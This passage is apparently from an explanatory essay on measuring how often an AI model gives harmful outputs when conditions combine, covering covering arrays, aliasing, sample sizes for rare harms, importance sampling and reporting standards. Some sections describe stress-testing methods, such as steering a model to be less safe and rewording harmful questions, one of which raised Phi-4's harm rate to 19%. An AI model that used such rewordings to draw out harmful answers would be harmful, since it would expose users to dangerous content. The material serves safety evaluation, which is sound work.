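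Covering arrays are small sets of tests that include every pair of settings, and they are meant to expose failures. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of ordinary software in which testing all pairs of settings could detect over 70% of faults, and testing all triples about 90%.

Those percentages count distinct faults and don't show how often requests fail. One fault might affect half of all requests, while another might affect one in a million. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues add that faults in learned systems don't always reproduce, so running each combination once may not be enough. If the odds rule were right for the assistant, running each of the array's four cells (000, 011, 101 and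 110) once would produce no harmful output about 86% of the time.

Covering arrays aren't always the best way to find failures either. Wan and Wang looked at questions that a model passed under each alteration alone but failed under some combination. With 25 combined tests per question, pairwise covering arrays found 53% to 57% of these questions for the two Qwen models. Testing the strongest alterations first found 65% to 68%, and starting with the combinations that had failed most often in other models found about 80%. A developer with joint results from earlier models can use them to choose tests for a new one, but collecting those results would take many joint runs.

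Running each cell of the array many times would give good rates for those four cells, but the causes would remain mixed up. Malicious intent is present in 101 and 110, where exactly one of the other two factors is at its unusual level. It is absent in 000 and 011, where the other two factors match. The estimated effect of intent is

average rate in 101 and 110 − average rate in 000 and 011.

If the adding rule holds, this gives 2.25% − 0.35%, or the correct 1.9 points. If an interaction between the sensitive domain and tools raises the rate in cell 011 by one point, the estimate falls to 1.4 points, although the effect of intent hasn't changed. Statisticians call this *aliasing*. In this array, each factor's main effect is mixed with the interaction of the other two. The edgeless graph can predict cell 111 from these four cells only because it sets those interactions to zero.

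More runs reduce random error but can't undo aliasing. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) shows this for five changes to the design of a small language model. Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 possible combinations, each with two random seeds. These 16 were a much better choice than the assistant's array because they mixed each single effect only with the interaction of the other four changes. But they still mixed each pair's interaction with that of the remaining three. Sengupta warns that a small measured effect could be the sum of two large ones that cancel out.

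The study also shows how testing one factor alone can mislead. Adding a gate to the model's attention layers reduced prediction error by 0.019 when Sengupta made only that change to the baseline model, but it made almost no difference on average across the 16 combinations.

A developer can fix this by running the missing half of the combinations, or at least those that separate the explanations in question. For the assistant's array, the missing half is 100, 010, 001 and 111. The one-factor suites already cover the first three, so a developer who has run both the array and those suites only needs to run 111 to find out whether there is a three-way interaction. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) also offers a statistical test of whether the mixed-in effects are zero, but the test is for experiments that cover every combination.

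### How many runs rare harms need

Fifty runs are enough for cell 111 only because harm may be common there. Measuring the harm rate to within about 30% of its value takes around 43,000 runs at baseline, where the rate is 0.1%, but about 170 where the rate is 20%.

Developers often mainly want to show that a harm rate is low. Kaur calculates how many independent runs this takes if none produces harmful output. The middle column gives the number of runs needed for a system with the stated harm rate to have less than a 5% chance of producing no harmful output. The last column gives the larger number needed for such a result to shift the odds a hundredfold towards the system having half the stated rate rather than the stated rate itself.

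| Harm rate | Runs for a 5% chance of a false clean result | Runs for a hundredfold shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,097 |

The hundredfold shift would suit a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe system a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one. Many public benchmarks are far too small to provide such a shift when failure rates are low. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would have a 59.4% chance of passing all of them. If the prompts are independent, passing all 520 supports a weaker claim, that the rate on similar prompts is below 0.57% with 95% confidence.

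Skilled human testers can get stronger evidence from fewer attempts, but Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the last answer, has run only one trial. A second trial needs a different tester who has no information from the first. To interpret a failed attack, an evaluator also needs to know how often the same method succeeds on a model known to have the dangerous ability and on one that is acceptably safe.

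### Estimating rare rates with fewer samples

*Importance sampling* can reduce the number of runs by making harm artificially common and then correcting for it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe and generated answers from the altered version. They weighted each harmful answer by

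probability under the original model / probability under the altered model.

If harmful answers are a thousand times as likely under the altered model as under the original, each harmful answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. So if 50 of the altered model's 500 answers are harmful, the estimated rate for the original model is 0.05 / 500, or 0.01%. In the experiments, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

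The method needs access to the model's weights, which most outside evaluators don't have. The tests covered fairly small open-weight models that answered single questions without extended reasoning or tools, so using the method for cell 111 would require further work.

The experiments also show why a cell rate needs many different prompts. The researchers had a language model reword harmful questions without trying to jailbreak the target. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised Phi-4's estimated rate from about one in a million to 19%.

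Angell and colleagues then used the estimates to predict the worst rate among unseen questions, and predicted it well. But they split the rewordings at random into fitting and test sets, so nearly every original question had versions in both. The result is therefore good evidence that the predictions hold for new wordings, but much weaker evidence that they hold for new subjects or untested cells.

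Another method gives a guaranteed minimum rate of harmful answers to a prompt. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search the possible answers to one prompt for harmful ones and add up the model's exact probabilities of producing them. Any harmful answers the search misses can only raise the total, so the method can show that a prompt exceeds a risk limit but not that it is safe.

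Developers also have to decide when to stop looking for new kinds of failure. An ordinary confidence bound requires the number of runs to be fixed in advance, so it isn't valid if the developer keeps checking and stops as soon as the result looks good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next output shows a kind of failure not seen before, and this bound stays valid however often the developer checks it.

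The overall bound can be low even when a rare cell is untested. If 0.01% of requests fall in cell 111, a sample of 10,000 requests from normal use will include about one of them. Even if that cell always fails in a new way, it adds only 0.01% to the bound. Li and colleagues extend the method to tests that use a different mix of tasks from real use, so the developer could test cell 111 more often and correct for the difference.

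### What a stated result must contain

A reader can judge a predicted rate only if the report separates measurements from assumptions. Before any joint run, the developer might report the following for cell 111.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Cells measured | 000, 100, 010 and 001, with the runs, distinct prompts and harmful outputs in each |
| Cells inferred | 110, 101, 011 and 111 |
| Combination rules | adding for the low estimate, odds ratios for the high one |
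| Dependency graph | no edges under either rule |
| Usage share of 111 | 0.01% if conditions are independent, 0.3% if they cluster |
| Predicted rate in 111 | 2.5% to 20% |
| Contribution of 111 | 0.00025% to 0.06% of all outputs |

The report should also state the model version, system prompt, grader and definition of harm. Without the combination rules, the contribution of 111 could be as high as 0.3%.

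The two ends of the stated range differ by a factor of 240. The rate accounts for a factor of 8 and the usage share for a factor of 30, so better usage data would narrow the range more than a perfect measurement of the rate. If the developer did 50 runs of cell 111 and found 10 harmful outputs, the 95% range for the rate would be 10% to 34%, and the cell's contribution would be between 0.001% and 0.1%. The upper end is higher than before because the earlier range left out sampling error.

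*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests a way to show how much of an estimate comes from ignorance. An analyst reports three amounts instead of a single probability: how much the evidence supports an outcome, how much it counts against it, and how much it leaves open. The paper is about AI catastrophes, but the method also works here. If we assume independent usage and use only the four tested cells, 0.16% of the assistant's outputs are harmful, 98.61% are harmless, and 1.23% are unknown.

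The report should also state what it counts. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic's documentation reports that it gave an answer worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the documentation doesn't give the number of bad answers. The figures therefore give a rate per prompt but not the rate per answer, which is what users would experience.

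### Signs of an unsupported estimate

A reviewer should be suspicious of an estimate for a combination of conditions if:

- It gives one figure for an untested cell and doesn't name the combination rule.
- The only evidence for the graph is that it fits the cells used to build it.
- It says that two conditions don't interact but includes no test with both present, or too few runs to detect an interaction that would matter.
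- It treats the share of passed tests in a covering array as a failure rate.
- Its error is in percentage points and is larger than the harm rate it predicts.
- It reports zero harmful outputs as a rate of zero, with no upper limit.
- The number of outputs is much larger than the number of distinct prompts, but the margin of error treats every output as independent.
- It multiplies overall percentages to get usage shares, without considering whether malicious users seek out sensitive subjects or tools.
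- The range covers sampling error only and ignores the choice of combination rule.
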